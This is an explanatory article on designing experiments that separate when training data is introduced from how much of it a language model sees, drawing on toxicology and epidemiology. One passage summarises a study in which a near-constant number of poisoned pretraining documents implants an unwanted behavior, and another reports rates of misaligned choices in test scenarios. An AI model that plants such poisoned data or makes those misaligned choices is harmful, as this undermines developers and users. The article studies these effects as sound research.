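# Separating timing from quantity when measuring effects of training data on model behavior

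## How a model is trained, and what "when" and "how much" refer to

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by working through a very large collection of it in some order. To find out how one kind of text affects the finished model, researchers can change how much of it the model gets or when in training the model gets it. In practice, changing one tends to change the other. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a model on 600 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). They introduced text meant to make the model safer, such as examples of refusals, from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. A run that gets this text only from the 60% mark to the end gets 60% less of it than a run that has it throughout. If the two models then behave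 differently, the cause may be the later start or the smaller amount, and comparing them won't show which. Sam and colleagues mention in passing that their design gives the models "various amounts" of safety text.

The *target data* is the kind of text whose effect is being measured, here the safety text. The *replacement data* is the ordinary text that replaces the target data in runs, or periods of a run, that leave it out.

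### A training run, step by step

Training begins with parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, set at random. The model takes in a batch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The *loss* is a measure of how badly it did. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came at position i, then over a batch of n tokens

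L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

The training program works out the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters θ would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ ∇L(θₖ)

That is one *gradient step*. Real optimizers rescale the gradient first, but in all of them the *learning rate* ηₖ controls how far one batch can move the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model went through 1.1 million steps of about 19.9 million tokens each, or roughly 22 trillion tokens, before its later stages of training began.

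The learning rate follows a rule that developers fix in advance, the *learning-rate schedule*. It usually opens with a *warm-up*, a climb from near zero to the peak, which, as Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, explain, steadies the first part of training and lets the model tolerate a higher peak. Two shapes are common after that. Under *cosine decay* the rate slides down a half-wave all the way to the end. With W warm-up steps out of T, the formula in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is

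η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W)))

A *stable-then-decay* schedule (usually called warmup-stable-decay) holds the learning rate at its peak and lowers it only in a final stretch, typically the last 20% or so of training. If we ignore warm-up and assume the rate falls to zero by the end, a cosine run is at 35% of its peak rate after 60% of training, while a stable-then-decay run is still at 100%. "After 60% of training" therefore refers to rather different learning conditions under the two schedules.

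A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at some step. Researchers can restart from a checkpoint with different data, so several runs can share the same early training, which only has to be done once. The *K2-Horizon* developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually kept one in every 5,000 steps, so the kept checkpoints are about 100 billion tokens apart. Restarting works better under some learning-rate schedules than others. Dremov and colleagues note that training resumes cleanly from anywhere in the constant stretch, but that a run that continues past the end of its cosine does worse than one whose cosine was planned for the full length.

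Some parts of a training run are random, and the *random seed* is the number that determines them. In the fifty runs in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the seed determined the starting parameters and how documents were divided into batches. Two runs with the same plan for when target data appears can therefore use any particular document at different points in training.

### Pretraining, midtraining, post-training

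Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model produced by the previous stage. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. *Post-training* comes last and turns this text predictor into a usable assistant through example conversations, comparisons of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and gets a score.

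*Midtraining* comes between pretraining and posttraining, and is a looser term than either. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialized data with general pretraining data. The published cases the paper cites take up between 2% and 20% of training. For the *Olmo 3* (2025) models, midtraining was 100 billion tokens after as many as 5.9 trillion of pretraining, with a further 50 or 100 billion on long documents. In *K2-Horizon* it was about 1.9 trillion tokens, and the learning rate first rose back to its pretraining peak and then fell to a tenth of it. So a change in data mixture often comes with a change in learning rate. A phrase like "the last 10% of training" is also unclear unless the writer says which stages it counts.

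### The exposure schedule and the amount

Let t count the tokens a run has gone through and let D be the total. The *share* p(t) is the fraction of tokens around point t that are target data, anywhere from 0 to 1. The whole course of p over the run is the *exposure schedule*. A paper on data quality, *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026), uses the same notation for the proportion of good data at each time. Adding the shares up over all tokens gives the *amount*, the total number of target tokens the model trains on, repeats included:

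Q = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(D)

In the opening example, the schedule is zero up to a starting point s and then, for simplicity, constant at p. The sum reduces to Q = p × (D − s), so changing s changes both the timing and the amount. For example, if p were 10% (an invented figure) and D were 600 billion tokens, starting 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through training would give 60, 48 and 24 billion target tokens.

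In general, timing and quantity can vary independently, since very different schedules can have the same total. Five billion target tokens can be 1% of a stretch of 500 billion or 10% of a stretch of 50 billion, and the shorter stretch can come anywhere in the run. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) takes the budget of target data as given and studies how best to spread it over training, whereas most earlier work on data mixtures studied how much to draw from each source. Developers already vary the schedule. NVIDIA, for instance, switched *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) to a mixture dominated by high-quality sources 80% of the way through its pretraining tokens.

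### What people mean by "how much"

Q is one of several quantities called the "amount" of data. A model can see 10 billion target tokens once, or 1 billion ten times. With U *unique tokens* and R passes through them, the total is R × U. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), four passes through a corpus of about 570 billion unique tokens made up 2.28 trillion tokens of training. Whether that counts as four times the data depends on how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured this for models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, and tokens in later passes were worth less. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were on average worth half a fresh token by the fourth or fifth pass; with 300 tokens per parameter, this happened at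 about the tenth pass. These values are based on loss, and a behavior might respond to repetition differently.

They also found that going through one portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte (loss per byte of text), even though the models had seen the same tokens equally often. The spacing of repeats is also a kind of timing, and a total of target tokens does not show it.

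The amount of a given kind of training data can be reported as a count ("the model saw 250 documents") or as a share ("the documents were 0.001% of its training data"). The two are interchangeable within a single run, but the same count is a smaller share of a longer run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) placed documents designed to implant an unwanted behavior in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was about the same, so a forecast based on share would have been badly wrong. This can't be explained just by larger models learning more from each document, because the number of documents still determined the outcome when Souly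 and colleagues halved and doubled the ordinary data for their two smaller models without changing model size.

Share can matter as well as count. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. For a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, recall stayed near zero until the biographies made up more than about 30% of the mixture, then climbed. When they kept the share at 20% and trained sixteen times longer, until each biography had come up about 3,000 times, recall was still near zero. The model learned less from roughly 102 billion biography tokens at a 20% share than from about 13 billion at 40%.

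The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two experiments required different things of the model. Souly and colleagues tested one narrow behavior, while Gu and colleagues trained a very small model to store facts about 320,000 people as it was also learning from web text. Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for limited capacity. When the facts make up less than a certain share of the training data, the model lowers its overall loss more by using that capacity for web text. Nobody knows which case is the better guide for most of the behaviors that matter in safety research. This makes timing experiments harder to interpret, because fitting the same amount of data into a shorter period raises its share, and that alone might change the behavior. Experimenters do best to report unique tokens, passes, share and number of documents separately, even though no design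 can hold all of them fixed at once.

### What people mean by "when"

"When" can also refer to several things, and a study that varies "timing" may change any of them. Target data has a *start* and an *end*, and the *duration* is the stretch between them. The *training still to come* is the tokens the model trains on between seeing the target data and being tested, during which it may lose some of what it learned.

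*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) includes three models that differ in several of these respects at once. The target data were synthetic documents about AI systems that choose well in high-stakes situations. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, another only in midtraining, and the third only in a short extra stage at the end. The positions below are in billions of tokens, rounded, and exclude post-training, which all three models later went through. The last column gives how much training remained after the average target token, assuming the target tokens were evenly spread.

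| Target data present | Start | End | Duration | Share | Amount | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0 | 550 | 550 | about 1% | 5.5 | 275 |
| Midtraining only | 500 | 550 | 50 | about 1% | 0.5 | 25 |
| Extra stage only | 550 | 551 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second model has the same share as the first but an eleventh of the amount. The third keeps that amount, but its share is fifty times higher and it trains for a billion tokens longer. In ordinary speech, people would describe both changes as "later".

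Liu and colleagues write the model that enters post-training as a function of the start time and the specialized data's weight in the mixture. If the end of the phase is fixed, these two determine the amount of specialized data, so the amount cannot be set independently.

### What counts as an effect on behavior

A behavioral effect is a change in how the model responds to an input, and researchers usually express it as a rate. Sam and colleagues report how often a model goes along with harmful requests, which is roughly the reverse of a refusal rate. Tice and colleagues gave their models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action, and counted the misaligned choices. On the scenarios their documents covered, the rate was 45% for the model trained without the documents and 9% for the model that had them throughout training. Accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of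 questions with known answers, is also a rate of this kind.

Loss averages over every token in a body of text, most of which have nothing to do with the behavior in question, and a model with higher loss can even perform better later. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared 8-billion-parameter models with and without a final lowering of the learning rate. The model without it finished pretraining with a loss 0.127 higher than the best of the others, but after fine-tuning on example conversations it scored slightly better than any of them, by 1.1 points on an average of three benchmarks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a milder mismatch, in which lower pretraining loss tends to go with better results later, but models with similar loss sometimes perform differently. Loss on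 the target data can be more informative than loss on text in general. Gu and colleagues saw their threshold in validation loss as well as in recall.

The size of an effect also depends on the training stage at which it is measured. Sam and colleagues tested each model after pretraining, again after instruction tuning, and again after fine-tuning on harmless math problems. Tice and colleagues measured the 36-point gap between 45% and 9% before post-training. After both models received identical post-training, and with good conduct requested in the system prompt, the rates were 34% and 9%, a gap of 25 points.

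## How toxicology separates dose from timing

Toxicologists, who study how substances harm living things, had to separate timing from quantity long before language models existed. If a woman starts taking a drug earlier in pregnancy and continues to the end, the fetus also gets more of it. The *dose* is the quantity of a substance that a person or animal takes in, and it corresponds to the amount of target data in a training experiment.

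### Why equal doses can do unequal harm

The oldest formula in the field treats the total as all that matters. Haber's rule, named after the German chemist Fritz Haber, concerns gases. If C is the concentration in the air and t is how long an animal breathes it, then

C × t = k

where k is a constant for a given gas and a given degree of harm, such as the death of half the animals. Ten minutes at 100 parts per million (ppm) should then do as much harm as five minutes at 200 ppm, since both come to 1,000 ppm-minutes.

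Ten Berge, Zwart and Appelman (1986), in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases*, checked this against the raw data of published animal experiments that had varied both concentration and time. They used probit analysis, which fits an S-shaped curve to the fraction of animals that die as exposure rises. The product C × t did not always predict deaths well. A formula with one more parameter often did:

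Cⁿ × t = k

When n is above 1, concentration counts for more than time. *Value of the Haber's Law Exponent (n) for various gases and vapors* (2008), a table from California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), gives n as 1 for phosgene, 2.7 for hydrogen cyanide and 3.5 for nitrogen dioxide. Take the two exposures above and suppose the gas is hydrogen cyanide:

100^2.7 × 10 ≈ 2.5 million

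200^2.7 × 5 ≈ 8.2 million

The shorter, stronger exposure is about 3.2 times as large on the scale that predicts deaths, although the two doses are equal under Haber's rule. This doesn't mean 3.2 times as many deaths, because the curve relating exposure to deaths isn't a straight line. The ratio is 5.7 for nitrogen dioxide and 1 for phosgene, so Haber's rule holds for phosgene. A few values of n in the table are below 1. In one experiment on rats, n for methyl isocyanate was 0.5, so the longer, weaker exposure would do more harm.

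The exponent can vary even for a single gas. For chlorine in rats, OEHHA lists 2.8 for exposures of 30 to 60 minutes but 1.0 for exposures of one to four hours, and two studies of chlorine in mice gave 1.3 and 3.5. It is safest to use a fitted exponent only within the range of exposures used to fit it.

For some cancer-causing chemicals, the exponent belongs on time instead. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids* describes the formula C × tⁿ = constant, which the pharmacologist Hermann Druckrey and colleagues supported with experiments on substances such as diethylnitrosamine. When n is above 1, a long, weak exposure does more harm than a short, strong one with the same total dose. Whether it is worse to concentrate a dose or spread it out therefore depends on the substance, and researchers have to test each one.

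### Critical windows

None of these formulas includes the age or stage of development at which exposure happens, which can matter more than anything else for an embryo. The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in early pregnancy around 1960. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug damages the embryo from day 20 to day 36 after fertilization, and that exposure before or after this period is thought to do no damage. Toxicologists call such a period a *critical window*.

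Within the window, the day of exposure determines which part of the body the same dose harms. According to *Thalidomide—Then and Now*, doctors saw defects of the outer ear when the mother had taken the drug between days 20 and 24, of the limbs in general between days 24 and 30, and of the legs between days 27 and 34. Exposure between days 24 and 34 was associated with dislocated hips.

Dose seems to explain very little about the birth defects thalidomide caused. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* reports that a single 50-milligram tablet was enough to cause defects, and *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy* states that the defects showed no relationship to dose. The second claim is hard to be sure of because thalidomide also caused an unknown number of miscarriages. If larger doses killed more embryos, records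 of the children who were born would understate the effect of dose.

A critical window also applies only to a particular kind of harm. Vargesson mentions evidence from animals that thalidomide can damage the brain late in fetal development, well after the limbs are no longer vulnerable. A researcher who examined only the limbs would conclude that late exposure was harmless.

### Experiments that set dose and timing separately

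Researchers can vary dose and day of pregnancy independently in animal experiments, which they can't do with medical records. The most direct design uses one group of animals for each combination of dose and day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low dose causes defects in 10% of the young whether the mothers get it on day 8 or day 12, while a high dose causes them in 20% on day 8 and 60% on day 12. Raising the dose then adds 10 percentage points on day 8 and 50 on day 12. The 40-point difference between those increases is the *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of dose depends on the day. An experiment with only the high dose would show that day 12 is more dangerous at that dose, but it couldn't show that the two days are equally dangerous at the low dose.

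The doses have to be in a range where the outcome can still change. If one tablet of thalidomide on the right day already produces the full set of defects, two tablets can't produce more, and dose will look irrelevant. The days also have to be comparable, which is hard to ensure when results come from different species. *A Barrier to Understanding Teratogenicity* (2025) lines up human, rat, mouse and hamster pregnancies mainly by the number of somites, the blocks of tissue along an embryo's back that later form vertebrae and muscle. Somite counts track the stage of development better than days do.

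A *split-dose* experiment gives one group of animals the whole dose at once and another group the same total in two halves with a gap between them. If the concentration stays the same and only the exposure time is divided, Haber's rule and ten Berge's formula both predict no difference, because neither has a term for the gap. A difference therefore points to something the formulas leave out. If the split dose does less harm, the animals may have repaired some of the damage during the gap. One of the halves may also have fallen outside a critical window, so an experimenter who wants to measure repair has to keep both halves within the same stage of development.

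*Stop-exposure* studies end the dosing early and keep observing the animals. *Toxicology and Carcinogenesis Studies of 1,3-Butadiene (CAS No. 106-99-0) in B6C3F1 Mice*, from the US government's National Toxicology Program, includes one that also compares groups at equal total exposure. Four groups of 50 male mice breathed butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, for six hours a day, five days a week, for 13 to 52 weeks. They spent the rest of the two-year study in clean air. The program chose the concentrations so that two groups received about 8,000 ppm-weeks and the other two about 16,000. The table gives the results for lymphocytic lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, and for hemangiosarcoma of the heart, a cancer of the lining of blood vessels. The heart figures come from the program's summary of the same study, *Target Organs and Levels of Evidence for TR-434*.

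| Exposure | Total (ppm-weeks) | Lymphoma | Heart tumors | Alive at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 ppm for 13 weeks | about 8,000 | 34% | 14% | 5 of 50 |
| 200 ppm for 40 weeks | about 8,000 | 12% | 30% | 9 of 50 |
| 625 ppm for 26 weeks | about 16,000 | 60% | 26% | 0 of 50 |
| 312 ppm for 52 weeks | about 16,000 | 8% | 66% | 1 of 50 |

At the same total, the short, strong exposures caused far more lymphoma. With 16,000 ppm-weeks, the rate was 60% in mice given the short, strong exposure and 8% in mice that breathed 312 ppm for a year. Even mice that received half that total at 625 ppm had more lymphoma than the 312 ppm group. Melnick, Huff and colleagues (1990) had concluded from earlier results of the same experiment that concentration multiplied by duration did not predict lymphoma (*Inhalation toxicology and carcinogenicity of 1,3-butadiene in B6C3F1 mice*).

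Heart tumors showed the opposite pattern, partly because lymphoma kills early. A mouse that dies of lymphoma at 40 weeks can't develop a heart tumor at 80. When the National Toxicology Program corrected for early deaths, the heart tumor rates in the two 8,000 ppm-week groups rose from 14% and 30% to 31% and 47%, which narrowed the relative gap between them. Early deaths had a larger effect on the results for mice that breathed 625 ppm without a break. All of them died before the end of the study, and only 5% had heart tumors, a lower rate than in mice whose exposure stopped after 13 weeks. Judged by heart tumors alone, more butadiene would have looked safer. Stopping the exposure kept some animals alive long enough to show later effects. The program also found five brain tumors in the two groups that breathed 625 ppm for a limited time, compared with none in 574 untreated males from its earlier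 studies.

The equal totals in this experiment rule out total dose as the explanation for the differences in lymphoma, but they don't show that timing was the cause. All four groups started at the same age, and the groups in each pair differed in both concentration and duration, as well as in how much of the two years remained after exposure ended. To test whether age at exposure matters, an experimenter would give every group 625 ppm for 13 weeks and start some groups later than others. If the study ends when all the mice are two years old, the later groups have less time to develop tumors, so a lower rate might reflect either lower sensitivity or shorter observation. If every group gets the same observation time after exposure, the later groups are older when the study ends.

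### Estimating an effect for each week

Nobody can assign pregnant women to breathe polluted air in chosen weeks. Researchers who want to find critical windows for air pollution have to use the exposures that people happen to have had, and separate the weeks statistically. The usual tool is the *distributed lag model*. Leung, Neophytou and Wilson (2026), in *Gestational misalignment with fixed exposure windows*, write it for birth weight as

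yᵢ = Σₜ aᵢₜ θₜ + Lᵢ′β + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the birth weight of baby i, aᵢₜ is the pollution its mother breathed in week t of pregnancy, and θₜ is the change in birth weight associated with one more unit of pollution in that week. The term Lᵢ′β represents the effects of other characteristics of the mother and where she lives, and εᵢ is whatever the model doesn't explain. Pollution in one week is usually close to pollution in the next, which makes the separate θₜ hard to estimate. Researchers therefore constrain θₜ to change smoothly from week to week.

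If every θₜ has the same value θ, the first sum is θ times the total exposure, and timing makes no difference. The hypothesis that only the total matters is therefore a special case of the model. A critical window is a stretch of weeks in which θₜ is further from zero than in other weeks.

A simpler and more common method averages exposure over each trimester of pregnancy and runs a separate regression for each average. Wilson, Chiu and colleagues (2017) tested whether this method finds the right window of exposure in *Potential for Bias When Estimating Critical Windows for Air Pollution*. They used real weekly measurements of fine-particle pollution for 238 births in and around Boston, but simulated the health outcome so that they knew which weeks mattered. They then analyzed the data using separate trimester regressions, one regression with all three trimester averages, and a distributed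 lag model. The separate regressions gave biased estimates and identified the wrong windows.

Pollution varies with the seasons, so a mother's exposure in one trimester predicts her exposure in the others. In slides on the study, Wilson (2018) gives the correlation between first- and third-trimester exposure as 0.66, and the second trimester's correlations with the first and third as −0.34 and −0.40. Suppose that only first-trimester exposure affects birth weight, lowering it by 10 grams per unit of pollution. If exposure varies equally in all three trimesters, a regression on the third trimester alone will show a loss of 6.6 grams per unit (10 × 0.66), and a regression on the second trimester alone will show a gain of 3.4 grams. With the small samples typical of such studies, chance could easily make the third trimester's effect look like the strongest.

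Putting all three trimester averages in one regression reduced the bias, because each estimate then allows for the other two. Wilson reports that this regression usually recovered the right pattern, but the distributed lag model did best overall. The distributed lag model can also find a window that begins or ends mid-trimester, which a trimester average blurs. None of the methods was biased when the simulated pollution had no effect, so the danger is attributing a real effect to the wrong period.

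The same difficulty can make an effect of total exposure look like an effect of timing. *Traffic-Related Atmospheric Pollutants Levels during Pregnancy and Offspring's Term Birth Weight* (2007) found the clearest association between fine-particle pollution and birth weight in the third trimester. The paper cautions against reading this as a critical window, because third-trimester exposure also correlated most strongly with average exposure over the whole pregnancy. The third trimester would therefore have shown the clearest association even if only the average mattered.

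Distributed lag models need an exposure history of the same length for every baby, but pregnancies end at different times, so some researchers fill the weeks after birth with zeros. Leung and colleagues point out that babies born later then have fewer zeros, which makes the filled-in exposure depend on the length of the pregnancy. Longer pregnancies also produce heavier babies. In records of 393,204 births in Colorado, this method made each extra microgram of fine particles per cubic meter appear to add 76 grams to birth weight, while four other ways of handling the missing weeks gave a loss of about 3 to 5 grams. The smoothness constraint increased the error by spreading the false effect into weeks before birth.

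Even with better statistics, researchers have not yet agreed on which weeks matter. *Early Life Ambient Air Pollution and Child Neurodevelopment* (2026), a review of studies that follow children over time, found no window that appeared consistently across them. It also cites one set of distributed-lag analyses that failed to confirm most of the windows the review had highlighted.

### Smoking, where age, start and duration are tied together

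Doctors commonly summarize a smoking history in *pack-years*, the number of packs a day multiplied by the number of years. This applies Haber's rule to cigarettes, and it predicts lung cancer risk very poorly. Julian Peto's *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years* (2012) gives the extra yearly risk of lung cancer in smokers as roughly proportional to cigarettes per day times the fourth power of years smoked. Half a pack a day for 40 years and two packs a day for 10 years are both 20 pack-years. The formula gives 40⁴ × 0.5 = 1,280,000 for the first and 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 for the second, so the extra yearly risk at the end of the longer habit is 64 times as high.

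The evidence goes back to a long-running study of British doctors. Doll and Peto (1978), in *Cigarette smoking and bronchial carcinoma*, followed the doctors for 20 years. (This Peto is Richard.) For those who had started smoking between the ages of 16 and 25, and who smoked no more than 40 cigarettes a day, they fitted the yearly rate of lung cancer between ages 40 and 79 as

0.273 × 10⁻¹² × (cigarettes per day + 6)² × (age − 22.5)^4.5

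For a 60-year-old who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, Doll and Peto's formula gives about 220 lung cancer cases per 100,000 people a year. Smoking 40 a day instead of 20 multiplies that rate by 3.1, and smoking 20 a day for ten more years multiplies it by 2.9. Doll and Peto cautioned that serious biases might affect the exact form of the relationship between daily cigarettes and the cancer rate. In Julian Peto's version, the rate rises in a straight line with daily cigarettes, though he too notes signs of an upward curve.

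The formula contains age where one might expect years of smoking. For people who never quit,

years smoked = current age − age at starting

so any two of the three determine the third. Nobody can compare two continuing smokers who differ in only one of them. If both are 60 and one started ten years later, that one has also smoked for ten years less, and if both have smoked for 30 years, the later starter is older. In the doctors' data nearly everyone began at about the same age, so current age and duration rose together and the fit couldn't say which one was driving the risk.

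Julian Peto argues that smokers' lung cancer risk depends on how long they have smoked, and that aging itself is irrelevant. Non-smokers' risk also rises, with about the fourth power of age, as expected if random damage to the lungs builds up from birth, and smoking adds a faster process that begins with the first cigarettes. People who quit provide a natural stop-exposure study, in which their yearly risk stops rising and stays roughly level for more than a decade, even as they age. Peto accepts that age, or age at starting, might still have some effect of its own, for example if smoking promotes the growth of cells that had already taken the first step towards cancer.

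Others have kept pack-years and added a correction. In a model associated with the epidemiologists Jay Lubin and Neil Caporaso, which *Phase I Metabolic Genes and Risk of Lung Cancer* uses, the odds of lung cancer relative to a non-smoker are

1 + β × d × g(n)

where d is pack-years, n is cigarettes per day and g is a curve fitted to the data. With d fixed, a higher n means a shorter habit, so g measures whether it matters how fast a smoker gets through a given total. Peto thinks this starts from the wrong quantity. By his formula, the extra relative risk per pack-year for a pack-a-day smoker who began at 15 is 0.45 at age 40, 0.51 at 60 and 0.49 at 80. That looks like a constant of nature, and it is why models based on pack-years can fit well. He calls it an accident of arithmetic that depends on people starting at about 15. The same formula applied to a 60-year-old who began at 35 gives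 about 0.09. A measure that works well in the available data can fail for a history that is rare in them, and where most people start at the same age, the data give little warning.

*Risk of lung cancer in relation to various metrics of smoking history*, from a study in Montreal, describes pack-years as adequate for some purposes, partly because people who quit long ago tend to have smoked for fewer years, so the total captures some of the benefit of quitting. This is a drawback when studying timing, because one number mixes how much people smoked with how long ago they stopped.

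### What carries over to training a model

The same mouse can't live its life twice on different dosing schedules, so the National Toxicology Program could only compare group averages, and it needed 50 animals in each group because no two respond alike. A researcher can, however, retrain a model from the same starting parameters, with the same batches in the same order, and change only where the target data appears. Within such a pair of runs, there are no differences like smoking or neighborhood to adjust for, though it takes more runs to find out whether the result holds for other starting parameters.

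The experimenter also sets the exposure schedule, so exposures in different periods don't have to be correlated the way the seasons made them in Boston. But a poor choice of training runs can reintroduce the correlation. Across the four schedules that Sam and colleagues compared, having safety text in the first 20% of training correlates at 0.58 with having it in the next 40%, nearly as high as the correlation that biased the trimester regressions.

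Ten Berge's formula also has a rough counterpart for training data, shareⁿ × duration. In the biography experiment by Gu and colleagues, doubling the share more than offset a sixteenfold cut in duration, so n would have to be at least 4 if the formula held. A power law may well not fit, though, given the threshold they found. Squeezing a fixed amount of target data into a shorter period raises its share, so this method has the same weakness as comparing the butadiene groups with equal totals.

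The comparison between toxicology and training is less exact for control groups. Control mice breathe ordinary air, with nothing added in place of the butadiene. In a training run, other data always replaces the data left out, so the measured effect is that of exchanging one kind of data for another, and the replacement data may also affect the behavior.

Embryos also develop on a biological schedule that models lack. An embryo's ears form at about the same time whether or not the mother takes thalidomide, so researchers can make a calendar of critical days. A model changes only when it trains, and how far it has developed after 100 billion tokens depends on its size, its learning rate and the data, including the target data. If a sensitive period exists in one training run, it may come at a different token count, or a different percentage of training, in another.

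Mice in a stop-exposure study continue to age in clean air after exposure ends, which gives tumors time to appear. A model does not change between training steps, so a researcher who wants to see what happens to an effect after the target data ends has to continue training on other data. That training can itself weaken the effect.

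## What can be held fixed, and what cannot

Before choosing runs, a researcher has to decide which models to compare and what to hold fixed across them. Moving target data to another point in training always changes something else, whether the amount of target data, its share of the mix, or the training that follows it. The researcher can only choose which of these changes to accept.

### Amount, share and duration

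If the target data has a constant share p over a stretch of d tokens, the amount is

Q = p × d

This is the *amount constraint*. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so if the stretch starts later but ends at the same point, either the amount falls or the share rises. To keep both the same, the researcher has to move the end along with the start.

Multiplying share by duration gives the quantity of data when an experiment doesn't report it. Liu and colleagues trained models on 128 billion tokens each to test whether a higher share of code could make up for introducing it later. They compared a 10% share from 42 billion tokens onward, 20% from 63 billion and 30% from 84 billion, which works out to 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code. The models' loss on code got worse with each later start even though the quantity of code increased, so a shortage of code can't be the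 reason. A high share can't be the whole reason either, because an 80% share gave the best results of all when it began early.

### Before, during and after

The other piece of arithmetic concerns the length of the run. If b is the training before the target data, d the stretch that contains it and a the training afterwards, then

b + d + a = D

The *length constraint* is that, when the total number of training tokens D and the number of target tokens d are fixed, each extra token before the target data leaves one fewer after it. Suppose two models each train on 100 billion tokens, including a 10-billion-token block of target data. The first gets the block after 20 billion tokens and the second after 60 billion, so the first has 70 billion tokens left after the block and the second has 30 billion. If the second model shows a larger effect, it may have been at a more sensitive stage when it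 was trained on the block, or it may have had less later training in which to lose what it learned. Extending the second run to 140 billion tokens gives both models 70 billion tokens after the block, but the second then trains on 40 billion more tokens in total.

The same holds for target data spread over a long stretch of training. A target token at position t has D − t tokens of training after it, so the average position of the target tokens and the average number of tokens after them add up to D.

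Studies of radiation have the same problem as studies of smoking. Sadetzki and Mandelzweig (2009) explain in *Childhood exposure to external ionising radiation and solid cancer risk* that studies can estimate the effects of only two of three variables: age at exposure, time since exposure and current age. Model developers can at least train for longer, or give the target data its own learning-rate schedule, as in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), but each method solves only part of the problem.

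Even a set of runs with many different lengths leaves something undetermined. Suppose the behavior changes by α for each token before the target data, β for each token after it and γ for each token of total length. Now add any number s to α and to β, and subtract it from γ. The prediction for a run changes by

s × (b + a − D) = −s × d

which is the same for every run with the same d. A different baseline cancels it out, so many sets of slopes fit the results equally well, however many runs there are. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) derives the equivalent result for studies that try to separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth. The straight-line parts of the three effects are mixed together, but the curved parts can still be separated.

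For training data, this means that a gradual decline in sensitivity is harder to establish than a *sensitive period*, a stage with a clear beginning and end in which the same data has a larger lasting effect than at other stages. If models are especially sensitive between 30 and 50 billion tokens, the peak stays there when the researcher lengthens the run, whereas a peak caused by the amount of later training would shift to stay at the same distance from the end. Telling the two apart requires runs of several lengths and assumes that the separate effects are additive.

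### Four runs with the same total

The four runs below each total 100 billion tokens. All figures in the table except the share are in billions of tokens.

| Run | Target data present | Share | Amount | In first 60 | In last 40 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 100 | 4% | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 50 |
| B | 60 to 100 | 4% | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 80 |
| C | 60 to 100 | 10% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
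| D | 0 to 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 50 |

Comparing A with B is a *start-time experiment*, which varies when the target data is introduced and then keeps it in until the end of training. The two runs therefore differ in the amount of target data as well as its timing, which Sam and colleagues list as a limitation of their own start-time experiment.

Comparing runs A and B is still useful to a developer who has plenty of target data and only wants to know whether to include it from the beginning or from the 60% point. The comparison doesn't show why one model turns out better. It is also little use to a developer who has 4 billion target tokens and intends to use them all, because run B leaves out 2.4 billion of them.

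That developer needs to compare A with C. This is an *equal-amount comparison*, in which both runs use the same target tokens the same number of times but at different points in training. Comparing B with D does the same with less data. Keeping the amount equal requires a share two and a half times as high in the late run of each pair. If the behavior has a threshold share, like the one Gu and colleagues found for recalling biographies, run C might show a strong effect only because 10% is above the threshold and 4% is below it.

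A fifth run could remove the difference in share by using 4% target data for the first 40 billion tokens and none afterwards. It would then match run B in amount, share and duration. But the length constraint still applies, so the new run would have 60 billion tokens of ordinary training after its target data ends, while run B has none.

A and D differ in amount but not in period, and so do C and B, which both use the late period. In each pair the share has to change with the amount, so these comparisons can't show whether a model responds to the number of target tokens or to how densely they occur.

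### Defining the effects

With all four runs, a researcher can define each effect as a difference between measured results. Suppose the measurement is the percentage of harmful requests that each finished model refuses, with these invented results:

| Amount | Throughout | From the 60% point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | A: 60% | C: 56% |
| 1.6 billion | D: 48% | B: 20% |

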